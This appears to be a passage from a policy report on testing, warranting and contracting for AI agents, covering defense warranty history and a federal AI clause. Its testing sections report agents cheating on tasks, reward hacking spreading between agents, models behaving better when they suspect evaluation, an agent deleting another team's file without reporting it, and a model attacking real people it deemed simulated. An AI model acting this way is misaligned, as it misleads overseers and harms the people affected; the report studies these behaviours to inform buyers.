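| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 2,500 hours |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no test run fails. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper bound after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. After 373 such runs, the agency can rule out failure rates above roughly 0.8% with 95% confidence, but an agent that handles 10,000 claims a month could still close about 80 of them wrongly.

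The runs also have to be independent. Running the agent 500 times on one document shows how much its behavior varies on that document, but reveals very little about how it will behave on other documents.

Requiring zero failures is simple, but it rejects many good systems. The next table gives the chance of passing each of three tests that protect the buyer equally well against a system that fails once in 100 runs.

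| Pass mark | Fails 1 in 100 | Fails 1 in 200 | Fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 299 runs | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| At most one failure in 473 runs | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| At most three failures in 773 runs | 5% | 46% | 99% |

With the shortest test, a supplier whose system fails only once in 1,000 runs has a one-in-four chance of rejection. Longer tests reduce that risk but cost more, so the parties should agree on who pays for the extra runs. They should also limit retesting. A system that fails once in 100 runs has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, whichever of these tests is used, even if nobody improves it between attempts.

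### What a public tracker can tell a buyer

The 4.1% and 0.8% in the first table are cheating rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat to complete them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

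A buyer choosing a model can learn a lot from a gap between 4.1% and 62.8%, but smaller gaps are less reliable. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer would need 249 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate were 1.2%, but only 37 if it were 7.8%.

The score is also an average over scenarios. A model could reach 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The difference matters a lot to a buyer whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan helps by publishing results for each of the scenarios' 11 environments, but it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. A benefits agency therefore can't check whether any scenario resembles a claim with an unreadable document.

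Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its scores can help an agency choose a model and plan its own tests, but they cannot replace an acceptance test because they do not cover the integrator's instructions or the agency's permissions.

### When the test differs from the work

An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agency that tests one agent and then installs fifty with a shared record of completed cases could badly misjudge the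 failure rate, no matter how many times it repeated the test.

Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on cybersecurity exercises. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

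NIST, the US standards agency, describes one form of this, in which an agent uses information it would not have in real use. An agency that tests on last year's claims could easily allow this by leaving the final decisions in the test files. The agent could then copy them and appear to judge every claim correctly.

Automated graders miss some of this cheating. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Meta test in which models had to find the cheating commands in 169 long records of agents at work. A record contained 264 commands on average, typically only one of which was a cheat. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the cheats it found with how often the commands it flagged were cheats.

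*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into its tasks so that software can reliably detect cheating without relying on a grader's judgment. A benefits agency could similarly plant unreadable documents in the test files and then check its database for closed claims. It should not rely on the agent's own summary.

### When the model changes after the test

A developer's update can invalidate an acceptance test. In the benefits case, the agent correctly passed unreadable documents to a caseworker for the first five months, so even a perfect test at delivery would have found nothing wrong. The agency's contract has to give it access to each new version for testing before the switch.

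Retesting can take less work than the original test. The integrator can run the same files through both versions, so people need to read only the cases where the outcomes differ. The comparison reveals new faults, but not those that both versions share. The agency should also add files that reflect changes in its own work, such as the phone photographs.

Unless the contract provides otherwise, the party that controls updates can change the product while the buyer remains bound by its acceptance of the old version. A tendency that arrived five months after acceptance is not a latent defect, because a latent defect must have existed at acceptance. Under the commercial terms, a supplier might also argue that its update substantially changed the product's condition and so ended the agency's right to complain about older faults. The parties can avoid both problems by treating every update as a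 new delivery, with its own test and acceptance.

### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

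A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's more direct measure of this effect, which uses readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

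One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the environment was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

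If a buyer's acceptance test had the same effect, failures would be almost five times as common in deployment as in the test. After 373 runs without a failure, the agency could rule out only deployment failure rates above about 4%, instead of those above 0.8%. It could not learn how large the effect is by doing more runs of the same kind.

A more realistic test may help. The agency could have the agent propose decisions on real incoming claims while caseworkers continue to make the actual decisions. The agent would have the same files and tools as after acceptance, although it might still notice that its proposals have no effect. Realism matters most for detecting shortcuts the model could have avoided. A model that cannot read a photograph will probably fail whether or not it suspects a test.

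A test failure should count even if the model thought the situation was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident in which Mythos 5 targeted real people during a British hacking exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In recreations of the exercise, it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence. A supplier should therefore not be able to dismiss a failed acceptance run by arguing that the agent had recognized the test.

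### What is missing from defense testing

Defense ministries have more testing expertise than most buyers, but their rules do not fully cover these problems. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They followed a hypothetical AI program and a hypothetical conventional software program through the documents and decisions that the planning phase requires, and judged whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for each one.

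They found a workable basis for testing AI and delivering it in stages, and consistent support for cybersecurity. Direction was weak or absent on four matters:

- governing the training data;
- tracing which model and data produced a result;
- deciding what should trigger retraining;
- managing performance that drifts over time.

Supplementary documents, including 2024 Pentagon guidance on AI testing, fill some of these gaps. But the documents that a program office must produce don't include these controls, so each office interprets the controls for itself. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the required documents.

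The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that defense programs had adopted modern software practices unevenly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that purchasing rules designed for fixed software work poorly for AI that is continually retrained. The Pentagon budgeted $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026.

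Lugo and Davis studied guidance and an imaginary program, so their results do not show how often real programs skip these steps. A capable office may do all of them without instruction. Still, the gaps closely match the weaknesses of a single acceptance test. If nobody recorded which model version the agency tested, it will be hard to prove that a defect existed at acceptance. If no document states when a changed model needs new tests, each side can later blame the other for not running them.

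Better guidance could also shift some risk to the government. If official guidance told the agency to look for a fault, the supplier can more easily argue that a reasonable inspection would have found it. This shift seems fair where the agency has the staff and access to follow the guidance, but not where the supplier withheld the model version or logs that the test required.

### Which anomalies a buyer could have found

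A buyer could reasonably have found a fault that appears within a few hundred runs of its own ordinary cases on the version it tested. It should also find faults in difficult cases it knew to expect, even if those cases are rare in a random sample. If the benefits agency had tested an agent that already mishandled unreadable documents, but had left such documents out of the test, it would be fair for the agency to bear much of the loss, because four photographs would have been enough to reveal the fault.

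The developer should keep the risk of rare faults that all customers share. If twenty agencies each tried to find a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 600,000 runs between them, while the developer could test for it once with about 30,000. For an agency that handles 10,000 claims a month, 30,000 runs is three months of claims. If a single failure would do little harm, the agency might as well watch for the fault in use, but a military buyer may not have that option.

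The developer should also bear the risk of faults introduced by updates that it releases without adequate warning or time to test, and of behavior that changes when the model detects signs of a test. It controls the training in both cases, and it can compare versions and examine the model's internal activity in ways that a customer usually cannot. The agency's contract is normally with the integrator, so the integrator would have to compensate the agency and then recover the money from the developer. To do that, the integrator needs matching terms in its own contract with the developer. Without them, a small integrator would carry a risk that it cannot detect and does not have the money to cover.

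The strongest objection is that developers do not know their customers' work. A fault that appears only with one agency's unusual forms may be as hard for the developer to find as a one-in-10,000 fault is for the agency. The agency should bear that risk if it knew about the forms and left them out of the test. If it included them and the agent passed, it has done what a reasonable buyer can do, and the supplier or developer should bear the loss. The agency is responsible for testing changes it makes after acceptance, such as accepting photographs or no longer requiring a caseworker's sign-off, provided the supplier has told it what the product can't handle.

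## Defense warranties and defects found after acceptance

Even a careful buyer will accept some systems with faults that its tests missed. After acceptance, it can demand a correction if it proves that the fault is a latent defect, or if it bought a warranty that covers the fault. From 1984 to 1997, Congress required the US military to buy warranties on most major weapons, and the results are evidence on whether sellers prevent more failures when they have to pay to fix them.

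### Thirteen years of compulsory warranties

Congress had heard for years that new weapons broke down too often or arrived badly made. According to *Weapon Systems Warranties*, a law journal article, Senator Mark Andrews believed warranties would stop slipshod work by making manufacturers responsible for it. The Department of Defense opposed a blanket requirement.

The law applied to production contracts for weapons that cost more than $100,000 each or more than $10 million in total. The main contractor had to guarantee that the weapon:

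- conformed to the design and manufacturing requirements in the contract;
- was free of defects in materials and workmanship on delivery;
- met the essential performance requirements, such as a required level of reliability.

If the weapon did not meet the warranty's terms, the contractor generally had to repair or replace it, or pay the government's cost of doing so. The two sides negotiated the warranty's price, its duration and any cap on the contractor's liability.

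The main evidence on how defense warranties worked is the Government Accountability Office's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996). The agency examined 38 contracts but found both warranty prices and claims for only eight of them, covering four weapons.

| Weapon | Price of warranties | Value of claims | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15E fighter | $12.0 million | $0.4 million | 3% |
| F-16 fighter | $43.0 million | $3.9 million | 9% |
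| C-17 transport aircraft | $37.5 million | $0.7 million | 2% |
| Multiple Launch Rocket System | $1.6 million | $0.1 million | 8% |
| Total | $94.1 million | $5.1 million | 5% |

Some of these claims figures were incomplete. On the largest F-16 warranty, for example, the Air Force had recovered $2.8 million. It had once projected that it would recover $9.9 million, but even that was little more than a third of the warranty's price. GAO estimated that the military was spending $271 million a year on warranties, not counting the cost of negotiating and administering them.

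Most failures never became claims. A mechanic's job was to get the aircraft flying again, not to keep a broken part until the contractor could inspect it. Mechanics also moved parts between aircraft, which could void the warranty. Air Force inspectors estimated that units reported only 15% to 20% of failures on the required forms. An Army study of 21 contracts at the command that bought tanks found 8,567 potential claims but only 537 actual ones. Contractors often disputed the claims they did receive. The F-15E contractor rejected 126 of 260 claims, some because the failed part was no longer available.

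Only the Secretary of Defense or another official at or above the rank of assistant secretary could waive the requirement if a warranty wasn't worth its price. Program offices expected unwelcome attention if they requested a waiver. They had made 21 requests since 1985, of which 15 succeeded. The F-16 office spent 11 months on one request and 8 months on another, and both failed. It then bought a warranty that the aircraft would reach 90% mission reliability. They had already achieved 97.2%, so the contractor took on no risk.

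Most of the procurement officials GAO interviewed did not think warranties had led contractors to improve their products. Contractors estimated how many failures to expect and included the cost in the price. Warranties were also poor insurance, because the military was usually the only customer and so paid the whole expected cost itself. The government might well have excused a major contractor from any warranty that threatened to ruin the company. Between 1959 and 1993, the Pentagon gave contractors more than $4.3 billion in extraordinary relief from losses.

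The Pentagon had asked for repeal in 1992, and an advisory panel recommended it in 1993. GAO agreed, proposing to leave the decision to each program's manager. A note in the U.S. Code dates the repeal to November 18, 1997.

### A warranty that paid

Twenty years after its 1996 report, GAO found a warranty that returned far more than it cost. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (2016) compared six ships, including a Fast Response Cutter. The Coast Guard paid $629,315 for a one-year warranty on the cutter, with no limit on repairs, and claimed more than $1.5 million of work under it.

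The Navy instead used a "guaranty", under which the shipbuilder had to correct defects but the government often paid for the work. On four ships with this arrangement, one of them the Coast Guard's, the government paid 89% of the cost of correcting the shipbuilders' mistakes, including a profit for the shipbuilders. When paint began to peel off one hull because the builder had prepared the surface badly, the Navy paid the builder $315,000 to repaint it. Navy officials argued that the arrangement kept purchase prices down, but they had no analysis to support this.

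Who paid for repairs also affected how hard buyers looked for defects. Commercial ship buyers told GAO that their warranty claims usually came to 1% or 2% of a ship's construction cost. Claims on one Navy destroyer came to 0.08%, although earlier reviews had found that Navy ships arrived with many defects. GAO attributed the difference to the Navy having less reason to find every defect when it would pay for the repair anyway.

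The cutter's warranty had other features worth copying. A replaced part got a new 12-month warranty. The Coast Guard had its own warranty engineer, whereas the Navy usually paid for one who worked for the shipbuilder. The builder sought matching warranties from its suppliers. On two earlier cutters, the Coast Guard made more than $10 million in claims, mostly for engine problems, and the engine supplier paid the engine claims.

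When a fault affected the whole class of cutters, the builder corrected it on the other ships at its own expense to avoid later claims. This is better evidence that the warranty improved quality than the size of the claims, since $10 million of engine trouble on two ships suggests the opposite. In January 2018, the Navy issued guidance that ended profits on such repairs, and it later began requiring the builders in three new programs to record defects and their estimated costs.

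### What the government can buy now

Warranties are now optional, and their benefits must be commensurate with their cost under Part 46 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, the current federal rules on quality. A contracting officer has to consider how complex and new the product is, how hard its defects are to detect before acceptance, what harm they could do, and whether the agency can track defects well enough to enforce the warranty. The text is still provisional, and in June the White House budget office was planning two more packages of proposed rules (OMB, 2026). For non-commercial products, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* generally also requires approval from the head of the contracting office, who may give it only if the benefits are expected to outweigh the cost.

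The usual remedies are repair or replacement at the contractor's expense, or an adjustment to the contract. If repair by the contractor isn't practical, the agency may keep the product at a lower price or have someone else repair it and charge the contractor. When the government specified the design, the warranty usually covers only materials, workmanship and conformity to the specification. Otherwise it also covers the usefulness of the design.

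If a defense office finds a defect after the warranty has expired and has no other remedy, it must notify the contractor and request a free repair, though the contractor can refuse.

The government also has a policy of insuring itself, so it generally bears the loss if a defective product damages other government property after acceptance. For items that the contracting officer has designated as high-value, such as aircraft, it also bears the loss of the item itself. It makes exceptions for bad faith or willful misconduct by the contractor's managers, for losses that the contractor's insurance covers, and for cases where the contractor would accept liability without raising its price. If a custom-built drone crashed because of a fault in its AI, the government might well bear the loss of the drone.

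This policy does not apply to commercial products or information technology, which together probably include most AI purchases. A supplier whose agent wipes an agency's database therefore can't rely on the policy, though the supplier's commercial terms may limit what it owes.

One defense clause, a warranty on technical data such as drawings, gives suppliers a reason to find their own mistakes. In the version for fixed-price incentive contracts, the contractor can owe damages of up to 75% of its target profit on top of the cost of correction. It owes no such damages for a defect it reports before the government discovers it. The clause probably doesn't cover model weights, but an AI contract could include a similar one. That would partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that investigating creates evidence against the investigator, at least where the supplier expects its customer to find the fault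 eventually.

### When a model's fault is a latent defect

Proving that a latent defect existed at acceptance can be easier for an AI model than for a machine. An engine wears with use, but a model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so the agency can rerun the failed cases on the version it accepted. If that version also treats blurred photographs as missing documents, the tendency was present at acceptance. This test works only if someone kept the version along with its instructions and settings. If the agency uses the model through the developer's servers, the contract should require the developer to keep them.

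However, the Pentagon's warranty rules define a defect as a characteristic that doesn't comply with the contract, so a harmful tendency isn't necessarily a defect. If the contract doesn't cover unreadable documents, the agency may have no claim, no matter how many people lose their benefits. The agency would also struggle to call a tendency latent if the developer had described it in the system card.

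A fault introduced by an update isn't a latent defect, and many warranties would not cover it because they cover only the product's condition at delivery. The agency needs a warranty that covers performance throughout the contract, or one that restarts with each update, as the cutter's warranty did for replaced parts.

Faults that appear only when the agent is used with the buyer's tools are the most open to dispute. Under the 1984 law, contractors did not have to warrant equipment that the government supplied, and an AI supplier could similarly blame the agency's old case database. If the contract required the agent to work with that database, its failure to do so is a defect in the product, and possibly a latent one. If the agency connected the database later without asking the supplier, the supplier has a good defense.

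### The old promises, rewritten for a model

The three guarantees that Congress required would protect the benefits agency to very different degrees.

| Guarantee | What the integrator would promise | Effect in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | "The agent will use the model version, instructions, tools and settings listed in this contract." | Helps only if the contract forbids unapproved updates |
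| Materials and workmanship | "On delivery, the weights will be intact, the servers correctly configured and the code free of programming errors." | None, because the agent worked on delivery |
| Essential performance | "When the agent cannot read a document, it will send the claim to a caseworker and leave it open in at least 999 cases out of 1,000, whichever model version we use." | Covers the wrongful closures |

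A materials and workmanship warranty would suit a fault like the server misconfiguration that put Thai characters into Claude's answers, but it would rarely cover behavior a model learned in training.

The parties also have to decide what triggers the supplier's duty. Under the military's failure-free warranty, the contractor corrected every failure, which was simple but expensive. A threshold warranty applied only when failures exceeded an agreed number. This suits AI products with a known error rate, but the threshold has to be realistic. On one batch of rocket launchers, the Army agreed to repair the first four failures of each launcher itself, then filed only about one claim per launcher. A systemic warranty covered faults that recurred across a whole fleet, if the government could prove the pattern. The Army's tank command had never won such a claim. Proof should be easier for a model,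 since all customers on the same version have the same weights, but someone still has to compare their records.

The remedies also need rewriting. GAO's *DOD Warranties* (1987) recommended that every warranty state whether the contractor might have to redesign the product. For AI, the contract should state whether "repair" includes retraining the model, or only changing the instructions or restoring an earlier version. An integrator that cannot retrain the model shouldn't promise to. If the agency wants the supplier to pay the staff overtime for reopening 1,200 claims, the contract has to include that cost, because a duty to repair the agent doesn't cover it.

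### Whether the warranty is worth its price

A warranty's expected payout is the probability of a covered failure, multiplied by the cost of correcting it and by the share of claims the buyer can prove. Suppose the benefits agency can buy a year's performance warranty for $35,000. The chance of a covered failure is 20%, and correcting one costs $250,000, including the overtime. The expected cost of failure is therefore $50,000, and the agency must prove 70% of its claims to break even.

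If the buyer documents half of the failures and the supplier accepts 80% of the resulting claims, the buyer is compensated for 40% of the failures. It recovers $20,000 on a warranty that cost $35,000, a loss of $15,000. The Army tank command made 537 claims from 8,567 failures. At that rate, the buyer would recover about $3,100, or 9 cents for each dollar of premium, even if the supplier accepted every claim.

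Suppose that for $5,000 a year the agency can store its logs properly and pay someone to prepare claims, which raises both figures to 90%. It would then succeed with 81% of its claims. The extra recovery alone would only just make the warranty worthwhile, but the supplier's incentives also change. Suppose the supplier can halve the chance of failure by spending $12,500 on extra tests. The tests would save it $10,000 if 40% of claims succeed and $20,250 if 81% do, so it runs them only at the higher rate.

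| | No warranty | Warranty, poor records | Warranty, good records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $0 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Record-keeping | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of failures | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Recovered from the supplier | $0 | $20,000 | $20,250 |
| Agency's total cost | $50,000 | $65,000 | $44,750 |

The two warranties pay out almost the same amount, about 58 cents per dollar of premium, but only one is worth buying. An auditor who compared only premiums with claims could not tell which. GAO's 1996 figures have this weakness, because a warranty that prevents failures also produces few claims. But GAO had other evidence that the weapon warranties belonged in the middle column. Failures were common and went unreported, and the officials who ran the programs saw little or no improvement. Their opinions are weaker evidence than reliability data would have been,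 but the military had collected little such data. GAO's *Administration of DOD Warranties* had already reported in 1989 that poor claims information was preventing proper evaluations.

### Whether AI suppliers would respond

A supplier that has already charged a fixed premium for a warranty keeps whatever it saves by preventing failures, so the argument that sellers simply add the expected cost of failures to the price is only partly convincing. The incentive to prevent them disappears if claims rarely succeed, or if the buyer pays for the repairs anyway, as the Navy did. An AI supplier that charges by usage can also profit from its mistakes, because the buyer pays again when the agent redoes a job it got wrong. The contract should make those repeat runs free.

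Buying AI also differs from buying fighter jets in ways that favor warranties. The Pentagon often helped design its weapons and inspected them during production, so it learned little about their quality from a warranty. A benefits agency knows far less about the model it is buying, and could learn something from a supplier's refusal to warrant how the agent handles unreadable documents. Suppliers that compete for customers also can't charge whatever they like for a warranty. And copying a log is much easier than storing a broken part, provided the agency does it before the log expires and privacy rules allow the supplier to see it.

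The insurance argument is less clear. An AI supplier can spread the cost of a warranty over many customers, which most weapon makers could not. But insurance works best when failures are independent, and customers who share a model can all suffer from the same bad update. If twenty agencies each claimed $250,000 in the same month, the integrator would owe $5 million after collecting $700,000 in premiums. A small integrator could offer this warranty safely only with a matching promise from the developer, like the one the cutter's builder had from its engine supplier. Developers' standard terms seldom include such a promise.

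## What AI contracts promise: commercial terms and the US government clause

An integrator usually has to accept the standard terms of the developer whose model it uses. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), a trade group's response to a federal proposal, describes the major developers' terms as standardized and non-negotiable. The group was arguing for lighter duties on its members, who sell to the government, but a small integrator has little bargaining power regardless. The US government is a large enough customer to insist on its own terms, and it began to do so in 2026.

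### What developers promise

The table compares OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, and Google Cloud's terms as they stood in 2025. The last row also draws on the companies' published retirement policies. Developers revise these documents often, so a buyer has to read the version attached to its own order.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
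| Warranty | The service will materially match its documentation | Service and outputs come "as is" | No promise that the service will be free of errors |
| Usual cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
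| Checking outputs | The customer's job | The customer's job, including deciding when a person should review them | Warning that outputs may be inaccurate |
| Notice of changes | Published retirement dates for models | At least 60 days before retiring a model | 12 months before ending a service, with exceptions |

OpenAI's warranty comes closest to covering an anomaly, but the customer has to find a statement in the documentation that the model contradicted, so the less a developer documents, the less it warrants. In the benefits case, the old model passed illegible documents to a caseworker without being told to. Unless the developer had documented that behavior, the new version didn't contradict the documentation.

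The indemnities are more generous. If a publisher sues an integrator because the model reproduced a copyrighted text, the developer defends the suit and pays, with exceptions such as when the customer supplied the text. None of the three companies offered a similar indemnity for claims that the system behaved badly. The difference makes some sense because the developer chose the training data and so is well placed to avoid copyright claims and estimate their cost, whereas the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the customer does with it.

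Customers may also have to indemnify developers. OpenAI's 2023 terms required business customers to cover third-party claims about the applications they had built. If the benefits claimants sued a developer with such terms, the integrator could have to pay the developer's costs as well as its own. It could not easily pass those costs on to a federal agency. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, which rules out most open-ended indemnities.

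The liability cap also limits how much an integrator can recover from the developer. Suppose an integrator serves twenty agencies and pays the developer $60,000 a year for each agency's use of the model. One bad update costs every agency $250,000, as in the warranty example, or $5 million in total. Even if the integrator proves that the developer broke a promise, it can recover no more than a year's fees, $1.2 million. The integrator bears the remaining $3.8 million if it gave the agencies a full warranty; otherwise the agencies do. Terms that cap liability usually exclude indirect losses too.

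Developers have a fair argument for capping their liability. They sell access cheaply to customers whose tasks they cannot see, and if they insured every task, cautious customers would have to pay for the losses of reckless ones. This argument is persuasive when a fault comes from one customer's inputs, such as an agency's blurred photographs, but much less so when it comes from an update the developer chose to release to everyone.

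The notice periods don't help much with updates either, because they apply when a model or service ends, not when its behavior changes. Customers can often avoid unannounced changes by requesting a dated version, which stays the same until the developer retires it. They then have until the retirement date to test the replacement.

### Three versions of a federal clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other federal agencies buy, so a clause in those contracts can apply to much of the government. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, traces GSA's AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, to a draft from January 2026. GSA circulated a second draft in March and formally requested comments on a third in a notice dated June 17. In late September it issued the final text as a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules that takes effect before the formal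 rulemaking.

GSA officials have had to use the clause in new solicitations since October 19. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Officials may also add new clauses to existing contracts with "appropriate consideration", which normally means the supplier gets something in return.

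The final clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It doesn't apply when a contractor uses a model only on its internal systems. A risk score that involves no language model also seems to fall outside it.

The drafts differed most over who is responsible for the companies that supply the AI. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the prime contractor (the company that signs the contract with the government) responsible for every "service provider" whose AI it used. A service provider was any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the system, even if it was not a subcontractor.

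In June, GSA replaced this single category with four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out:

- the developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model;
- the system operator hosts the model and runs it;
- the system integrator selects the model and configures it for a particular use, for example through system instructions;
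- the service provider delivers the finished product to government users.

Each role had its own flow-down clause, so the prime contractor had to identify its suppliers' roles and pass on the right terms. This scheme matches each party's duties to what it controls better than the March draft did, because a developer would answer for training and an integrator for its instructions.

In the final clause, GSA replaced all four roles with a broad definition of "subcontractor", which covers any supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. The prime contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI.

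| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor's duty for its suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | Due diligence in selecting and overseeing them | Best efforts to conduct due diligence |
| Suppliers covered | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| 72-hour notice of a breach of the clause | None | Any known breach | Material breaches |
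| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Cap on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage set by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |

The change of principle follows an argument from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, said that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). This makes sense for protecting data, the clause's stated purpose, because a company that never receives the government's files cannot leak them.

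The clause leaves a gap for anomalous behavior. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it handles government data and the clause can apply to it. If the integrator downloads published weights and runs its own copy, the developer never handles the data and has no obligations under the clause, even though any bad tendency it trained into the model is still in the weights. GSA had a practical reason to accept this gap, since an integrator that downloads a model under a public license has no negotiated contract in which to insert the government's terms. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had called flow-down to developers of open-weight models unworkable.

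### Why prime contractors objected

Most federal contractors integrate or use a language model that someone else built. The Coalition argued that these contractors should be responsible only for what they control. They cannot guarantee that a model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reviewing content, or make the developer disclose the intermediate steps behind an answer.

Under the June draft, a prime contractor could show due diligence by passing the terms on to its suppliers or by getting a signed attestation that they had complied. According to the Coalition, the major developers would accept neither. GSA's terms took precedence over conflicting commercial terms, but they could not bind a developer that had never agreed to them. The prime contractor could therefore owe the government something its supplier had never promised to provide. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised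 Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* adds that some AI providers may not even know they are supporting a federal contract.

Large technology companies also objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics, whose objections included the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

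The government's argument is that it has a contract only with the prime contractor, which chose the model and could have chosen another. If the contractor has to pay for its suppliers' failures, it will favor developers that accept responsibility, and over time more developers may do so to win the business. Tsoy's model only partly supports this argument because it assumes a buyer that can negotiate and can see the seller's investment in safety, whereas an integrator on standard terms can do neither.

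The Coalition proposed several remedies. One was a safe harbor for any breach caused by a developer's refusal to change its terms or disclose information. This would be fair to the integrator, but developers could escape the clause by refusing to cooperate, and the agency would bear the consequences. Another was to let contractors rely on published security certificates, which cover how a company protects data but not how its model handles an illegible document. The best proposal was that GSA itself negotiate with the leading developers and publish a list of those it had accepted. GSA has the bargaining power that integrators lack, and this would replace hundreds of separate negotiations.

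GSA settled on a "best efforts" standard, although the prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. American courts disagree about how much effort that phrase requires, so an integrator's safest course is to record what it asked each supplier and how the supplier answered. The clause therefore gives integrators a reason to ask good questions, although developers outside the contract have no incentive under it to answer.

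GSA also softened its requirement for the model's answers. The June draft required a model to be truthful, which the Coalition called unachievable because every language model makes factual errors. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to respond accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. In tort law terms, GSA moved from something like strict liability to something like negligence. That is easier for suppliers to accept, but an agency that receives false answers now has to show that the supplier's efforts fell short.

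GSA also dropped most of its language on "unbiased AI principles", which came from a 2025 executive order. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that people will disagree about what that phrase means.

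### The clause applied to the benefits case

If the benefits agency were federal and had bought its agent through GSA, the most relevant duty would be the contractor's duty to give notice of material changes. Will reports that the contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs.

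Under the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. If the final clause works the same way, the integrator in the benefits case would have had nothing to report, because it never reran its tests. If an integrator had noticed the problem on the first day and taken all seven days to report it, about 400 valid claims would have closed in the meantime, at 80 per working day. The developer thought the change was an improvement, and a rule that requires notice of harmful changes works badly when nobody yet knows that a change is harmful. Notice of every new model version before the switch would have been more useful.

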